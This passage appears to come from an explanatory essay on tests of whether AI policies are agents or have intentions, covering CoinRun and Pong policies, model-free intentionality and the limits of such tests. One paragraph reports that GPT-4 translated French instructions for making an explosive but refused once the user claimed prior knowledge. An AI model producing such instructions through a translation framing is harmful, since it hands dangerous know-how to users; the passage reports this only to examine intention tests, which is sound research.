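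The formal version compares the expected utility of the actual policy, π, with that of some alternative, π′:

E[utility of π] ≤ E[utility of π′, with outcome Y fixed as π would have made it]

If this holds, π was better than π′ because it secured Y. Ward and colleagues also require that Y contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects. As an invented example, suppose Bob's insurance pays £100,000 and he would give up £10,000 to avoid the risk of starting a fire. The fire is then worth £90,000 to him. Leaving the garage alone is worth £100,000 if the payment is guaranteed, so the condition holds for the money. But leaving it alone is worth nothing if only the destruction of Alice's car is guaranteed, so the condition fails for the car.

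This definition depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues retell a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. A result can therefore match an agent's goal and still be an accident, as when a policy reaches a high score by chance.

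Researchers usually can't inspect a policy's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the test agrees with the first definition if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only to gain something.

Researchers applied the test to two policies for CoinRun, a coin-collecting game. The first had ignored a displaced coin and run to the end of the level. It still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, so getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The second had trained with coins in many places. It stopped travelling to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Both policies had behaved the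 same way in levels with the coin at the end.

This result is in tension with the causal definition of an agent. Researchers did not retrain either policy after moving the coin, so the rule connecting screens to actions stayed the same. The second policy acted differently because the screen was different. Ward and colleagues count this as adapting, but on Kenton and colleagues' stricter view, a finished policy has not adapted unless the rule itself changes. The looser reading makes the test usable on real networks, but it also allows simple reactions to pass. A thermostat that stops heating once the room is warm would count as intending to warm it.

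The test can also mislead if the change that guarantees an outcome affects something else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have made avoiding harm weigh more heavily than being helpful. The same problem could arise in a game if the change that guarantees a point also alters a part of the screen the policy relies on.

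### Can a habit be intentional?

Many Atari policies are "model-free", meaning they learn which actions work without learning a model of what each action leads to. Such a policy can't predict outcomes, but Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that this does not rule out intention. They compare these policies with what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, deliberate thinking of System 2. People do most everyday things without deliberating, and philosophers often accept that habitual actions are intentional.

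Ashton and Franklin support their argument with R. A. Duff's legal definition of intention. Someone acts with the intention of producing a result if they want it, believe that their action might produce it, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that reward serves as the desire. Training makes an action more likely because that action has led to reward, and this history serves as a belief that guides action. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

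Ashton and Franklin also consider Duff's alternative, on which people intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. Some policies estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, and they suggest looking for something like disappointment in these estimates. In Pong, the estimate might drop sharply when the ball passes the paddle. But unless the estimate also guides the network's moves, the drop would show only that the network had learned to associate such situations with a lower score.

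One of Ashton and Franklin's own sources weakens their comparison with habits. The philosopher Markus Schlosser thinks habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person has at some point consciously formed a relevant intention. Someone who drives to work out of habit once decided to go there, but an Atari policy has no earlier decision behind it unless we count its designers' choice of reward. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that psychologists disagree about whether people have two systems of thinking.

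The paper concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that a model-free policy may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment in which it trained, because only that environment connects its actions to results. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' view of agency, and it means we can't find the intention by examining the finished policy alone.

### The tests applied to one Pong policy

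The table gives each test's probable result for a policy that wins at Pong by keeping its paddle level with its opponent's, and loses badly when the opponent stops moving. Nobody has run these tests on such a policy, so the results are inferences from how it plays.

| Test | What to check | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Does "it wants to win" predict its moves better than a mechanical rule? | Device, if the list of rules includes "stay level with the other paddle" |
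| Causal definition (Kenton and colleagues) | Would its policy change if its moves had different effects? | The finished policy is not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are one |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | How much better than chance does the goal of scoring predict its moves? | Well above zero in ordinary Pong, and probably much lower when the opponent stops |
| Frame-dependence (Abel and colleagues) | Which boundary, goals and kinds of change has the observer chosen? | No verdict until the observer has chosen |
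| Behavioural intention (Ward and colleagues) | Does it act differently once an outcome is guaranteed? | It intends to be level with its opponent, on the looser reading, but probably not to win the point |
| Habit-like intention (Ashton and Franklin) | Did training strengthen its moves because they earned points? | It intends to win points, if we include the game in which it trained |

The HackAtari experiment gives some support to the causal verdict. Policies trained from the start against the opponent that stops moving learned to beat it. Training produced a different way to play when the old one no longer worked, but policies that had already finished training did not find one.

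The result of the behavioural test of intention follows from how the rule works. If a researcher moved the policy's paddle level with its opponent's, the policy would stop moving it, because the paddle would already be where the policy was moving it. But a guaranteed point would probably make no difference unless something on the screen revealed it, and even then the policy would keep following the other paddle.

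### Limits of the tests

The first row of the table depends on which rules the observer has thought of. Suppose, using invented figures, that "it wants to win" gives each of ten observed moves a probability of 0.7. If the only alternative is random choice among up, down and stay, the goal is favoured by (0.7 / 0.333)^10, or about 1,700 to 1. If someone then suggests the rule "stay level with the other paddle", and this gives each of the same moves a probability of 0.9, the rule is favoured over the goal by about 12 to 1. People took years to notice this rule, so a strong result for a goal may mean only that nobody has yet proposed the right alternative.

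Leaving out a goal can lead an observer to underestimate how goal-directed a policy is. An observer who considered only the goals of winning and getting the ball past the other paddle would miss the possibility that the policy aims to stay level. To tell that goal from the rule, the observer would have to change the game, for instance by adding an obstacle that forces the paddle to find another way to get level.

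A thermostat can meet several of the tests. It is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, and it passes the looser version of the behavioural test for intention. It also gets the highest MEG possible for a system with two actions if it always switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it's warm, and if any other choice would leave the room further from the set temperature. Kenton and colleagues exclude an installed thermostat, but also most finished game-playing policies. Someone who thinks a skilled Atari policy is an agent and a thermostat is not needs a further condition, such as Dung's requirement of goal-seeking across many different situations.

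None of these tests measures whether a system is conscious. Terms such as "belief", "desire" and "utility" refer to quantities that help to predict behaviour, and those quantities could be the same whether or not the system feels anything. Consciousness can also occur with little goal-directed behaviour. A person who lies still and daydreams has experiences, but their movements give hardly any evidence of a goal.
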